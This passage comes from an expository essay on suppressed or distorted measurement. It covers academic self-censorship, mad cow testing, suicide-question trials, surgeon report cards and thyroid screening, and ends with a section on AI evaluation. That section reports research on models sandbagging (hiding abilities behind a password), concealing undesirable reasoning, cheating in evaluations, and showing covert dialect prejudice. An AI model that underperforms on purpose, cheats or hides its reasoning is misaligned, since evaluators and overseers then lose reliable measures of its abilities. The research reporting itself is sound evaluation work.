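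It does show how silence could mislead scientists about one another's opinions. For nine of the conclusions, the more confident professors were that the conclusion was true, the more reluctant they were to speak. The exception was the claim that academia discriminates against Black people, where those who doubted it were more reluctant. A psychologist who judged opinion in the field from conversations at conferences would therefore overestimate agreement with the more acceptable view in every case.

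The professors may also have overestimated the danger. On average, they rated their risk of being ostracized by some peers at 55 out of 100 if they shared their views. But they rated their own support for ostracizing a scholar who offered genetic or evolutionary explanations for group differences at only 15. Both ratings could be accurate, since a few hostile colleagues can do a lot of harm. Tenured professors were as reluctant to share their views as untenured ones, perhaps because tenure doesn't protect against insults. Punishment is less common than the fear of it but not negligible. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which 4% to 11% of American faculty had been disciplined or threatened with discipline over their teaching or research.

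The low response rate is a bigger problem here than in Kempner's survey. Clark and colleagues compared their sample with 300 randomly chosen professors from the same universities and found it similar in age, sex, rank and politics. But professors of the same age and politics can differ greatly in how much they hold back. Professors with a grievance had a reason to respond, while the most frightened had a reason not to. Across all ten topics, respondents' reluctance averaged about 40. The average for the whole group would be 22 if nonrespondents averaged 20, and 58 if they averaged 60.

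Both surveys also depend on people describing themselves accurately. Kempner asked what people had done, and someone could in principle check a report of a dropped proposal against a university's files. Clark and colleagues asked how people would feel in an imagined conversation, and nobody else can verify those answers.

### A company that wanted to test all its cattle

The US Department of Agriculture's motives were clear when it stopped Creekstone Farms, a beef company in Kansas, from testing its cattle for mad cow disease. The disease destroys a cow's brain, and people can apparently catch a similar, fatal illness by eating infected beef. In December 2003 inspectors found an infected cow in Washington State, and Japan, South Korea and Mexico stopped buying American beef. Creekstone, which claimed to be losing $200,000 a day, wanted to reassure its customers by testing all the cattle it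 slaughtered, roughly 300,000 a year.

The department refused to let Creekstone buy the test kits, and in March 2004 it restricted their sale and use to laboratories it had approved. At a department official's suggestion, Creekstone then asked the department to let Kansas State University designate the company's plant as a satellite of the university's approved laboratory. The department refused, saying that testing was "an inherently governmental function".

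The Department of Agriculture had a serious scientific argument, set out in the D.C. Circuit's *Creekstone Farms Premium Beef, L.L.C. v. Department of Agriculture* (2008). The rapid test can detect the disease only in the last two or three months before a cow shows symptoms. Symptoms take two to eight years to appear, five on average, but American farmers send most cattle to slaughter before the age of two, so an infected animal would nearly always pass. The department considered the test useful for cattle already sick, and had tested more than 750,000 animals in a 26-month surveillance programme. It argued that testing healthy young cattle had no value for food safety and was likely to produce false negatives.

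A label saying that Creekstone had tested its beef could therefore mislead customers, much as a sham safety test would mislead a court about an AI model. But the department could have let Creekstone test its beef and required it to explain the tests' limits. In his dissent, Chief Judge Sentelle wrote that the company only wanted to show foreign buyers that its beef was as well tested as beef from their own countries.

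The department also cited its duty to maintain confidence in American beef at home and abroad. A better test wouldn't remove this concern, because a correct positive result would also hurt sales. The concern has some merit, since a false alarm from a private laboratory could close export markets before anyone had checked it. *Court says U.S. can block mad cow testing* (Wray, 2008) reports that large meat processors also opposed Creekstone's plan.

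In August 2008 the appeal court ruled for the department by two votes to one. The case depended on a 1913 law that Congress had passed after dealers sold farmers useless serum for hog cholera. The law lets the department regulate products for the "treatment" of animals. Judge Henderson accepted that treatment could include diagnosis, even though the disease has no cure and the test works only on dead cattle, but Judge Sentelle disagreed. The court decided only that the department had the power to refuse, and left a lower court to consider whether it had used that power arbitrarily.

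This is clear evidence that a ban stopped a measurement, because Creekstone had a plan, a supplier and a commercial reason to pay for the tests. But the ban mainly hurt Creekstone's sales, and probably very little knowledge was lost. The department's surveillance programme found two infected cows among the 750,000 it tested. At that rate, Creekstone would have found fewer than one a year, and its healthy young animals were much less likely to test positive than the cows in the programme.

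The rule resembles Britain's plan to let only authorised testers check whether AI models can produce abuse images. Such a rule can prevent careless or misleading tests, but it also makes the government responsible for any useful test it turns down.

### From lost studies to lost discoveries

Case histories over-represent suppressed research that turned out to matter. Kempner started with everyone whose grants had come under attack, and Stark and Shah started with the leading causes of death. Neither selected studies by their findings, so their figures don't have that bias. Their figures also come from known totals. We know that 14 out of 82 people said they had dropped a study, but nobody knows how many forgotten surgeons had Ernest Codman's idea of following up every patient and gave it up.

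Stark and Shah's figures imply that about 37,000 papers on gun violence are missing, but nobody knows how many of them would have found something true and new, or how often anyone would have acted on the findings. The first good studies in a neglected field may be especially valuable, but once a field has thousands of studies, another may add almost nothing.

Some studies that seem lost are only delayed. One of Kempner's interviewees put a proposal aside and planned to return to it. Researchers who abandon a topic also usually study something else, just as the CDC's $2.6 million went to research on brain injuries. Suppose scientists drop 20 studies that would have produced two useful findings and replace them with 20 safer ones that produce one. Counting only the dropped studies would make the loss look twice as large as it is.

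The Traditional Values Coalition's list of more than 250 grants could provide a first estimate of how useful the studies that critics wanted to stop turned out to be. Its compilers seem to have picked the grants by searching for sensitive words, not by looking at results, and the NIH let all of the work go ahead. Researchers could compare what those grants found with what similar grants on safer subjects found. The comparison would miss the proposals that scientists were too nervous to submit.

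## Trials of whether asking, screening and publishing do harm

People who stop a study are sometimes trying to protect its subjects. Ethics committees have worried that asking people about suicide might make them consider it, and surgeons have warned that publishing their death rates would make them avoid the sickest patients. Researchers have tested both claims. Asking about suicide seems to be safe for most people, but publishing surgeons' results probably hurt some patients, at least in the first few years.

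### Questions about suicide

Many professionals worry that asking about suicide could do harm. About a quarter of the general practitioners and a fifth of the patients surveyed for *Screening for Suicidal Thoughts in Primary Care* thought that such questions could induce thoughts of self-harm. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members feared that suicide research might increase participants' risk. One cancer-care worker in the study *Practitioners' perspective* denied on a questionnaire that asking could trigger suicidal wishes, but told an interviewer that it was a worry.

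The worry that asking about suicide does harm has some basis. Suicidal behaviour clusters on psychiatric wards and briefly becomes more common after news coverage of a suicide. Some school suicide-prevention programmes have done no good and may have done harm, as Wellbery notes in a summary for family doctors. But screening differs from lessons and news coverage because it involves asking people how they have been feeling rather than telling them about suicide.

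Gould, Marrocco and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, ran the first large trial, with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned whole classes to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later they surveyed both groups again and asked everyone about suicidal thoughts.

| | Asked in the first survey | Not asked |
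| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distress score straight afterwards | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Average distress score two days later | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Depressive feelings | 13.3% | 11.0% |
| Suicidal thoughts after the first survey | 4.7% | 3.9% |

The students who had answered the suicide questions did slightly worse on every measure, but chance could easily explain differences this small. The gap in distress was 0.4 points, while students' scores typically differed from the average by about 10 points.

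The trial is less conclusive about suicidal thoughts, because few students had them. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.72 to 2.00. At the top of that range, asking would raise the share of students with suicidal thoughts from 3.9% to about 7.5%. The trial makes an effect that large unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one.

Depressed students seemed to benefit. According to PsychiatryOnline, 18.9% of those who had answered the suicide questions later reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 23.8% of those who hadn't. Gould suggested that being asked may have been a relief. But some students who had admitted to such thoughts in the first survey may have denied them in the second to avoid attention. *When Self-Reliance Is Not Safe* explains that parents could also withdraw their children beforehand. The trial may therefore have missed some of the students whose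 families were most worried.

A later trial in London enrolled 443 adults with signs of depression. Two weeks after a telephone interview, 28.0% of those who had answered questions about suicide felt that life was not worth living, compared with 24.1% of those who had answered questions about diet and lifestyle. Again, chance could explain the gap, and it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. They couldn't test whether asking leads to self-harm. Only about 3 in 1,000 such people harm themselves in a two-week period, so a trial would have needed more than a million participants.

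Reviewers have tried to overcome this by pooling studies. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) combined 13 articles and found no significant harm. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) pooled 18 studies, with 13,192 participants according to The Mental Elf. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly after people answered questions about suicide or saw material about it, and the odds of suicidal behaviour were 29% lower.

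Part of that apparent benefit may be natural recovery. In the London trial, 37 people had been thinking of taking their own lives at the first interview, and two weeks later 17 of them no longer were. In a study that compares people only with their earlier selves, such a change could look like an effect of the questions. *What's the harm in asking?* (Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues, 2022) pooled only the eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who weren't. It found no significant effect in either direction and called for more trials with a low risk of bias.

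### People who react badly

An average effect near zero can hide harm to some people and benefit to others. Harris and Goh, in *Is suicide assessment harmful to participants?*, measured the mood of 259 people before and after a test. The people who answered intensive questions about suicide and death did no worse on average than those who answered questions about quality of life, but 24% reacted negatively and 20% positively.

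Repeated questions may be harder on people who are already at risk. Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, interviewed 16 people who had left psychiatric hospital after a suicide attempt or crisis. An app had sent them questions four times a day for three weeks, then on two days a week for another 26 weeks, up to about 300 times in all. Some said the questions had triggered or intensified suicidal thoughts, but none said the questions had led to suicidal actions. In an earlier study the paper cites, 18% of participants said the questions had intensified their suicidal thoughts.

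People who feel worse while answering a question may wrongly blame the question. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)* describes a fairer comparison, in which one group answered questions about suicide on their phones for 14 days and another answered questions about other bad experiences. The groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or self-harm.

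Children are another possible exception. Hennefield and colleagues screened 192 children, most of them aged about ten, every week or every month for a year. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports that more screening did not lead to more suicidal thoughts. But the study had no unscreened group, and the result for the 68 lower-risk children was borderline, with their odds of reporting such thoughts rising by 4% with each survey week (p = 0.067). Only about ten of their answers (1.6%) were positive, too few to settle the matter. Hennefield and colleagues "want to be careful about claiming no risk".

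The trials therefore support asking people, even depressed people, a few plain questions about suicide. They provide much less evidence about harsher methods. *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide* notes that most of the laboratory procedures tested so far were of low to moderate intensity.

Even if asking about suicide is safe, it may not help. DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk*, studied 15,003 young people at a paediatric emergency department and found that screening more than doubled the detection of suicide risk. But *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents*, an overview of earlier reviews, found no studies on whether screening helps adolescents. For screening to help, someone has to respond to what it finds. Aseltine, James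 and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the SOS suicide prevention program*, randomly assigned 4,133 students to a school prevention programme or a control group. About three months later, students in the programme reported fewer suicide attempts.

### How the method of asking changes the answer

People may answer a question dishonestly even when being asked does them no harm. Turner, Ku and colleagues (1998), in *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, cite an estimate that face-to-face interviews with women had captured only 35% of the abortions performed in the United States. The researchers wanted to know whether young men would admit more on a computer than on paper.

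They randomly assigned 1,690 males aged 15 to 19 to one of the two methods. The computer group heard each question through headphones and answered by pressing a key. Portner (1998), in *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior*, gives these results:

| Reported behaviour | On paper | By computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex with another male | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| Crack cocaine in the past year | 3.3% | 6% |
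| Carrying a gun in the past month | 8% | 12% |

The two groups gave very similar answers about less stigmatised behaviour, so the computer didn't simply make people press "yes" more often. The young men may have felt that nobody would read an answer stored on a computer, and the headphones helped those who read poorly.

The size of the difference is uncertain because only about a fifth of the participants, some 340 people, used paper, and only about five of them (1.5%) reported sex with another male. If five more had done so, the rate among those who used the computer would have been less than twice the rate on paper, instead of nearly four times.

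A higher figure isn't always more accurate. IGF Culture Watch's *Kinsey, Computers and Kids* (1999) points out that 3.5% of the young men said women had paid them for sex, which the columnist finds unbelievable. In the computer group, more than twice as many reported insertive anal sex with a male as reported receptive anal sex with one. Partners outside the survey's age range might explain some of that imbalance, but the column is right that Turner and colleagues couldn't check any individual's answers.

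Computers have made people less forthcoming in other settings. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* describes an experiment with 368 adolescents in St Paul, Minnesota. They reported more drug use, crime and abuse on paper than on computers. Those who used a computer close to other students reported the least, presumably because their neighbours could see the screen.

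*Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment* found that 92.7% of 259 male sex workers in Mombasa, Kenya, told an interviewer they had had anal sex in the past three months, but only 78.0% reported it on a computer. The men may have told the interviewer what they thought the researchers expected, or had trouble using the computer. *Interviewing adolescent girls about sexual and reproductive health*, a study in Zambia, found that unfamiliar tablets and language problems could distort answers, and that girls might avoid asking for help because they feared seeming slow.

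The method may also partly explain why American sex surveys found far fewer gay people than either side had expected. In a later telephone experiment, adults were 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to report same-sex experience to a recorded voice as to a human interviewer.

### Hiding the answer from the interviewer

Warner (1965), in *Randomized Response*, proposed a method that protects people even if they don't trust the researcher. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a group, π, has taken an illegal drug. Each person spins a spinner where the researcher can't see it. With probability p it points to "I have taken the drug", and otherwise to "I have not taken the drug". The person says only whether the statement is true. The expected share of people who say yes is

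λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

Rearranging gives the share who took the drug:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.7 and 38% say yes, π is (0.38 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 20%. To check this, imagine 100 people, 20 of whom took the drug. About 14 of those 20 get the first statement and say yes. About 24 of the other 80 get the second statement and say yes, making 38 in all.

Anyone who answers yes can truthfully say that they might have been denying the drug use. The researcher still learns a little about each person, because the chance that they took the drug rises from 20% to 37% after a yes and falls to about 10% after a no. But a court that seized the answers couldn't establish what any one person had done. That protection would have mattered to the scientists who refused to answer Joanna Kempner's survey because they feared a subpoena.

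This protection costs precision, because the spinner adds noise. With n honest answers, the variance of the estimate is

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / ((2p − 1)²n)

The first term is the variance of an ordinary survey, and the second is the variance added by the spinner. When π is 0.2 and p is 0.7, the total is 1.47/n instead of 0.16/n, so the researcher needs about nine times as many people for the same precision. With 1,000 people, the 95% interval would be roughly 12% to 28%, compared with 18% to 22% if they all answered a direct question honestly.

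The spinner is worth the noise it adds only if enough people would lie when asked directly. With 1,000 people, it gives a smaller typical error than direct questioning once more than about 18% of the drug users would deny their drug use. The threshold is lower in a larger survey, because more answers reduce the spinner's noise but not the bias from lying.

Warner assumes that everyone follows the instructions, and small departures change the estimate a lot. If a tenth of the people who should say yes say no instead, the yes share falls from 38% to 34.2%, and the estimate drops from 20% to 10.5%. This could easily happen, since someone who has never used the drug may dislike having to say yes.

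Other versions lose less information. DRZE's *Randomized response* describes a doping survey in which athletes whose mothers were born between January and April had to say yes regardless of the truth, and the rest answered honestly. If a third of the mothers were born in those months and a fifth of the athletes had doped, the researchers would need only 3.5 times the usual sample.

### Report cards for heart surgeons

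New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and the following year the newspaper Newsday went to court and won access to individual surgeons' rates. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, which Ernest Codman had not done with his own results.

Surgeons can lower their published death rates by operating better or by refusing patients who are likely to die. Suppose again that surgeons lose 2% of their easy cases and 20% of their hard ones, and that 100 of their 1,000 patients are hard cases, 30% of whom would die without surgery. Turning those 100 away would lower the published rate from 3.8% to 2% but raise total deaths from 38 to 48. Risk adjustment removes the temptation only if it captures everything a surgeon can see.

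Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, before and after those states published report cards, with states that had none. They counted the outcomes of everyone admitted with a heart attack, including people who never had surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on would not affect which patients were counted.

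After publication, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than before, relative to those elsewhere. Surgeons performed more operations overall, but the increase was among healthier people. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may have been good for them. But treatment cost more and health outcomes were worse on balance, particularly among sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did net harm, at least in the short run.

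Surgeons' own accounts fit this. In Schneider and Epstein's (1996) survey of heart specialists in Pennsylvania, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Many surgeons disliked the report cards, so some may have exaggerated.

Other researchers were more favourable. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that between 1987 and 1992 deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among elderly New Yorkers, compared with 19% nationally. They also found that heart attack patients in the state became more likely to get a bypass, and that New Yorkers became no more likely to leave the state for surgery. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found that hospitals with poor ratings lost patients and later improved, though some improvement is expected by chance after an unusually bad year.

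These findings only partly answer Dranove and colleagues. Deaths after surgery would also fall if surgeons avoided the sickest patients, and a rise in total operations doesn't show who received them. Dranove and colleagues judged how ill patients were from their hospital use in the previous year, which is a crude guide to the state of someone's heart. This is a better objection, but it would produce a false result only if the measure had changed in New York and Pennsylvania around the time of publication and not elsewhere.

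Hospitals in northern New England measured deaths after bypass surgery without publishing individual surgeons' rates, so surgeons had little reason to turn patients away. The hospitals shared results with one another, trained staff in quality improvement and visited each other's operating theatres. O'Connor and colleagues (1996) reported that deaths fell by 24%, but there was no control group and deaths were also falling elsewhere.

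### Thyroid scans in South Korea

In 1999 South Korea started a national screening programme for several common cancers. It didn't cover the thyroid, but many clinics offered a neck ultrasound as a cheap extra. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in more than 40,000 people in 2011, and that the rate of diagnosis was about 15 times that of 1993. Deaths stayed at roughly 300 to 400 a year.

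Most of the tumours found by the scans were probably real but harmless. Autopsies show that about a third of adults have small thyroid cancers, most of which never trouble them. If most of the newly found cancers had been dangerous, many more people should have been dying of thyroid cancer before the scans began.

The scan is painless, but nearly all the diagnosed patients had surgery to remove some or all of the thyroid. Most then needed hormone tablets for life. About 11% developed a disorder of the glands that control calcium, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. If all 40,000 people diagnosed in one year had surgery, about 4,400 would develop the gland disorder and 800 would have paralysed vocal cords.

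Because this wasn't a randomised trial, it can't rule out that screening saved some lives. Later Korean figures show that the death rate fell from the mid-2000s, perhaps because of earlier detection or better treatment. But thyroid cancer killed so few people that any benefit was small compared with the number of operations. After a group of doctors publicly criticised the scans in 2014, thyroid operations fell by about a third within a year.

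Doctors could also have found the tumours and left them alone. Since 1993, Kuma Hospital in Kobe, Japan, has offered patients with very small thyroid cancers regular check-ups instead of surgery. In a published series of more than 1,200 patients who chose check-ups, none died of the disease.

### Three kinds of harm

Taking a measurement can hurt people, as asking them about suicide might. Acting on the result can also do harm, as it did when surgeons removed harmless tumours. And publishing the result can lead people to protect their reputations at others' expense, as some heart surgeons seem to have done.

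Researchers could separate these harms by varying who sees the result. They would leave one group unmeasured and measure a second but seal the results. In a third group, only the people who could act on the results would see them, and in a fourth the results would be public. Any extra harm in the second group would come from asking, any further harm in the third from acting, and any further harm in the fourth from publishing. (An AI evaluation that damages something while it runs would do so even with sealed results.)

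In a randomised trial in Ontario, Tu and colleagues (2009) published some hospitals' results for heart attack and heart failure care in early 2004 and the other hospitals' results more than a year and a half later. Early publication didn't significantly improve the main measures of care, though deaths from heart attacks were somewhat lower. The trial showed no sign of the harm that Dranove and colleagues had reported. But a hospital can't easily turn away someone having a heart attack, so publication gave the staff little opportunity to pick healthier patients.

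The three harms are sometimes hard to separate. Publication can distort the measurement itself, because people who expect the public to see a result may change what they record. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that after New York began collecting data for its report cards, the share of bypass patients whom hospitals recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in about two years. Patients can't have become that much sicker in that time. Some hospitals may have started keeping better records, but each extra illness they recorded also made a surgeon's adjusted death rate look better.

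It can also be hard not to act on a test result. Korean patients could have refused surgery, but few people who learn they have cancer want to leave it in place. American public health advisers therefore recommend against thyroid scans for people without symptoms. Their reasoning resembles that of a smoker who refuses a reassuring medical report because he doesn't trust himself to respond well to it.

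Sealing a result is sometimes wrong because someone ought to act on it. Spangenberg and colleagues told participants that nobody would monitor their answers and gave them emergency numbers to call. Those adults had agreed to this in advance, but it would be hard to defend a school that screened its students for suicidal thoughts and then filed the answers unread. A company that surveys distressed users of its chatbot can probably ask the questions safely, but it also has to decide beforehand who will read the answers and what they will do when someone is in danger.

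## Experiments comparing what AI models show with what they can do or favour

An AI model's answers can depend on how a tester asks, just as young men admitted to more in a sex survey on a computer than on paper. Researchers have compared models' first answers with better evidence about what the models can do, how they judge groups of people, whose lives their choices favour saving and whether they experience anything. Models often have abilities that a weak test misses. They can also judge people who write in a Black American dialect negatively, even when they give positive answers to direct questions about Black Americans. But researchers haven't shown that models hold stable values about nationality, or that any model has experiences.

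### Abilities behind a refusal

A test that counts only correct answers gives a refusal the same mark as a wrong answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from OpenAI's preparation of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI gave the model several biology tests. On one with long written answers, the safety-trained version scored 0.0 because it refused. OpenAI then retrained a copy to answer such questions and to be as good at biology as possible, and that copy beat the human experts' score.

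Wallace and colleagues attribute that gap partly to the end of the refusals, which had hidden some of what the model already knew, and partly to the new biology and better web searching that the copy learned in retraining. Even the retrained copy did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, a task that seldom provoked refusals.

The stronger test reassured OpenAI. The retrained copy did slightly better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk, so the comparison helped it decide to release gpt-oss. If the company had been unwilling to build the copy, it would have had only the zero result, which doesn't show what a determined person could do by retraining the model.

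Refusals may also hinder users less than an evaluator would conclude from asking each question once and counting the refusals. In a study by Scale AI, people without expert training attempted biology tasks using either several leading models or only an internet search. Those with the models did consistently better, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts. The models' refusals didn't appear to keep them from most of the relevant information.

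### Tests that stop too early

A model works through a long task by producing text, and testers usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) it can process. A model that runs out of tokens before finishing a task may still be able to complete it with a higher limit.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger inference compute budgets than usual and let them submit many answers to the same question. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

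| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
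| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are imprecise. The figure for FrontierMath was 11.7 ± 11.0 points, and that benchmark had only 12 problems.

Some of the improvement may also come from guessing, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later gave a different one. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each of 12 independent tries would get credit for 46% of its problems by luck. Whether this counts as an ability depends on the task. Someone attacking a computer network finds out at once whether an attempt worked, but a patient with 12 different diagnoses can't tell which to believe. On Humanity's Last Exam, models gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether each answer was right and 8.3 points without it.

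AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a much bigger gain, about 25%, on the same two software benchmarks. It starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, whereas the table starts from 7.3 million and 16 million, by which point the models had solved most of the tasks they would ever solve. The size of an elicitation gap therefore depends on how weak the weaker test was, so a figure for the gap means little without both budgets.

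The gap matters most when a dangerous ability is close to a threshold. AISI estimates the length of hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. For the most capable models, the estimate was about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that can complete eight-hour hacking tasks, only the test with the higher limit would trigger them.

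An attacker may need only money to close the gap between what a model shows in tests and what it can do. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' results by up to 59% and took no particular technical skill. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, better elicitation can improve a model about as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more computing power.

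But more effort doesn't always reveal more ability. METR usually tests models with simple scaffolds, which are software that lets a model work in steps and use tools. Sceptics suspected that models would do better in Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's products for programmers. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these products with METR's usual scaffolds by repeatedly resampling the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Opus's token budget in Claude Code barely changed its score.

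METR made this comparison for only two models, but any evaluator can run the same kind of check. If a much stronger method doesn't raise the score, the original test was probably strong enough.

Academic papers often leave out details a reader would need to judge whether the results reflect what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* found that only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. The median paper tested models that trailed the best available by about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was only a third as large among papers that gave their test dates. Careful papers may use newer models, or estimating the test dates of the other papers may exaggerate their lag. About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Slow publication and limited access to new models could explain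 much of the lag without any reluctance to measure.

### Models that hide an ability

A model might also score badly because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest to see whether testers would notice. One team built five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed at full ability but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team, without the password, had to find the two that were holding back.

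After 160 hours of work, the second team had judged only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it judged two correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

Yet retraining on a single worked example from the test restored the hidden ability every time. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) had already found that a few good examples were often enough to do this. But in the second team's experiments, the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a better score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything.

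A developer that only wants to know how dangerous a model is doesn't need to know why it scored low. It can train the model on a few examples and use the higher score. However, training a model only to stop refusing did not restore the hidden ability, so a helpful-only copy may still underperform. One example may also not be enough for a model that holds back for its own reasons, since the models tested had only learned to respond to a password. Training can also hide bad intentions, because a model penalised for undesirable reasoning may learn to conceal it while still acting on it.

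Ability is the easiest of the hidden properties to establish, because one real success is enough. If a model writes a working program, it has shown that it can, however often it failed under a weaker test. The tester still has to rule out cheating, because a model that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

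### Prejudice triggered by dialect

One success can prove that a model has an ability, but it takes more than one offensive remark to prove that the model is prejudiced. Voudouris and colleagues object that red-teaming produces vivid examples without showing how a model would behave across ordinary situations. To measure bias, a tester has to change one thing about the person being judged, keep everything else the same and see whether the model's judgement changes.

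In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. For example, "She be working late" means roughly "She usually works late". The texts never mentioned race, and the models had to judge the person who wrote them.

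The models were comparatively positive about African Americans when researchers asked about them openly, but much more negative when dialect was the only cue. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of those speakers, compared with 22.8% of speakers of standard English.

The gap between open and hidden attitudes was especially large in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026). Developers had trained both models with feedback from people, who presumably marked down racist remarks. Such a gap would be expected if that training taught the models how to talk about race without changing what they associated with the dialect. A developer who tested only the open attitudes would have concluded that the training had worked.

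Since the paired texts differ only in dialect, dialect must have caused the difference in judgement. The models may have been reacting to race, or they may have taken the dialect as a sign of informal writing or little schooling, but a job applicant would be worse off either way.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found the bias again, and found more of it when models rated the two texts in a pair together than when they rated them separately. An employer that uses a model to rank applicants against each other may therefore get more biased results than one that has it score each applicant alone. A developer who tested only individual scoring would underestimate the harm from ranking.

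*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from Western, East Asian, Middle Eastern and European developers and found hidden dialect bias throughout. The direction of the bias could change with the setting. Models favoured Nigerian Standard English most when they formally assessed tenants and penalised it most when they judged possible neighbours or roommates, so averaging these settings could make a biased model look neutral.

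The same study gives a reason to distrust exact bias scores. Its scoring method still produced scores noticeably different from zero when a trivial preference replaced the information about dialect. Testers should therefore compare the dialect result with this baseline. Several teams have found the bias in many models with different tests, so its existence is well established, but its size remains uncertain.

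The causes of dialect bias are less certain. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, were about 4% less accurate on texts in this dialect and often gave them lower scores. A developer that never measures dialect bias has little reason to check its training data or reward models for these problems.

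### Stereotypes in a word-pairing test

Psychologists have long used indirect tests on people who deny having prejudices. The best known, the Implicit Association Test, measures how quickly someone pairs words such as "flower" and "pleasant". Bai and colleagues adapted it for AI models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; published in a journal in 2025).

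A typical prompt lists words about careers and families and instructs the model to assign a name, such as Ben or Julia, to each. The score is the share of career words assigned to Ben plus the share of family words assigned to Julia, minus 1. If Ben gets five of seven career words and Julia gets five of seven family words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A perfectly stereotyped answer scores 1 and an even split scores 0.

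Bai and colleagues tested models that looked unbiased on ordinary tests for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found significant bias in the expected direction for 15. A high bias score could just mean that the model has learned a fact about how people write, since the task forces it to choose a name for every word. But they also had models make decisions about people, and these showed similar patterns. Models tended to suggest clerical jobs for people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names and supervisory jobs for people with typically white names.

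In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-pairing test on newer models and compared the models' direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning.

| Developer and model | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
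| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Meta (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

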